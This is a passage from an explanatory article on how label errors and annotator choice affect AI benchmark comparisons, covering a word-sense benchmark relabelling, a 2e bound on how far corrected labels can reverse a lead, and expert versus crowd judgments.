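Philippov and colleagues had no such sample, and their lexicographers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label. On the final labels, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points, or about 19 items, but Claude leads by about six items on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark. GPT-5.5's whole lead must therefore come from the 4,554 unreviewed items, many of which were skipped because GPT-5.5 agreed with the label.

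But the bias can't explain the language models' large gains. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection, and its score still rose 3.3 points in the last revision, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

As a partial substitute for a control sample, Philippov and colleagues checked how five other model families answered the unreviewed items. All five disagreed with the label on only 16 items, and at least four did on 51. This suggests that few obvious errors remain, but the check can't detect errors that the models share with the labels.

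### Comparisons that survive noisy labels

Correcting a label can change the gap between two models by at most two items, which happens when one model loses credit and the other gains it. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, correcting them can't reverse a lead of more than 2*e*. With 3% of labels wrong, a model that leads by more than 6 percentage points will still lead on the same test items after correction.

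This is the worst case, in which the trailing model is right on every mislabelled item and the leader gives the same wrong answer as the label each time. The 211 corrections in the word-sense benchmark could have shifted the gap between two systems by up to 8.7 points, and they shifted the gap between GPT-5.5 and SANDWiCH by 4.7 points. The rule applies only to scores that count matching answers, and the error rate has to come from a random sample.

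Changing the annotators can matter as much as correcting mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd judgments of which of two model responses was better. Even on items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The six models still ranked the same with either group's labels, because most of the reversals cancelled out.

The gaps between the six models also helped keep their ranking stable. Switching groups changed the models' win rates by different amounts, so Jha estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of changing places. With ten models spread over the same range of scores, the chance that at least one would change rank is 86%. A stable ranking of a few widely spaced models is therefore weak evidence that a crowded leaderboard would be stable too.

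Small leads are often uncertain even if every label is right, because they depend on which items were chosen. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that several models shared the top tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, 13 models were in that tier. Label errors add uncertainty that the usual confidence intervals leave out.

A benchmark user with the individual ratings can also score the models separately on items where annotators agreed and items where they didn't. If one model leads on both sets, random label errors probably don't explain the lead. If it leads only on the disputed items, it may be matching the habits of whoever labelled them. Items with high agreement are usually easier, though, so a test limited to them may no longer separate strong models.

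In the word-sense study, Philippov and colleagues also merged senses with very similar meanings, which raised the share of reviewed items on which all three lexicographers agreed from 35.5% to 63.1%. On the newest labels, GPT-5.5 still led SANDWiCH by 5.3 points, down from 10.4 with the finer senses, so the language model's advantage doesn't depend only on distinctions that experts struggle to make. But on the original labels, SANDWiCH stayed 0.2 points ahead even after the merging, so merging senses didn't make up for wrong labels.
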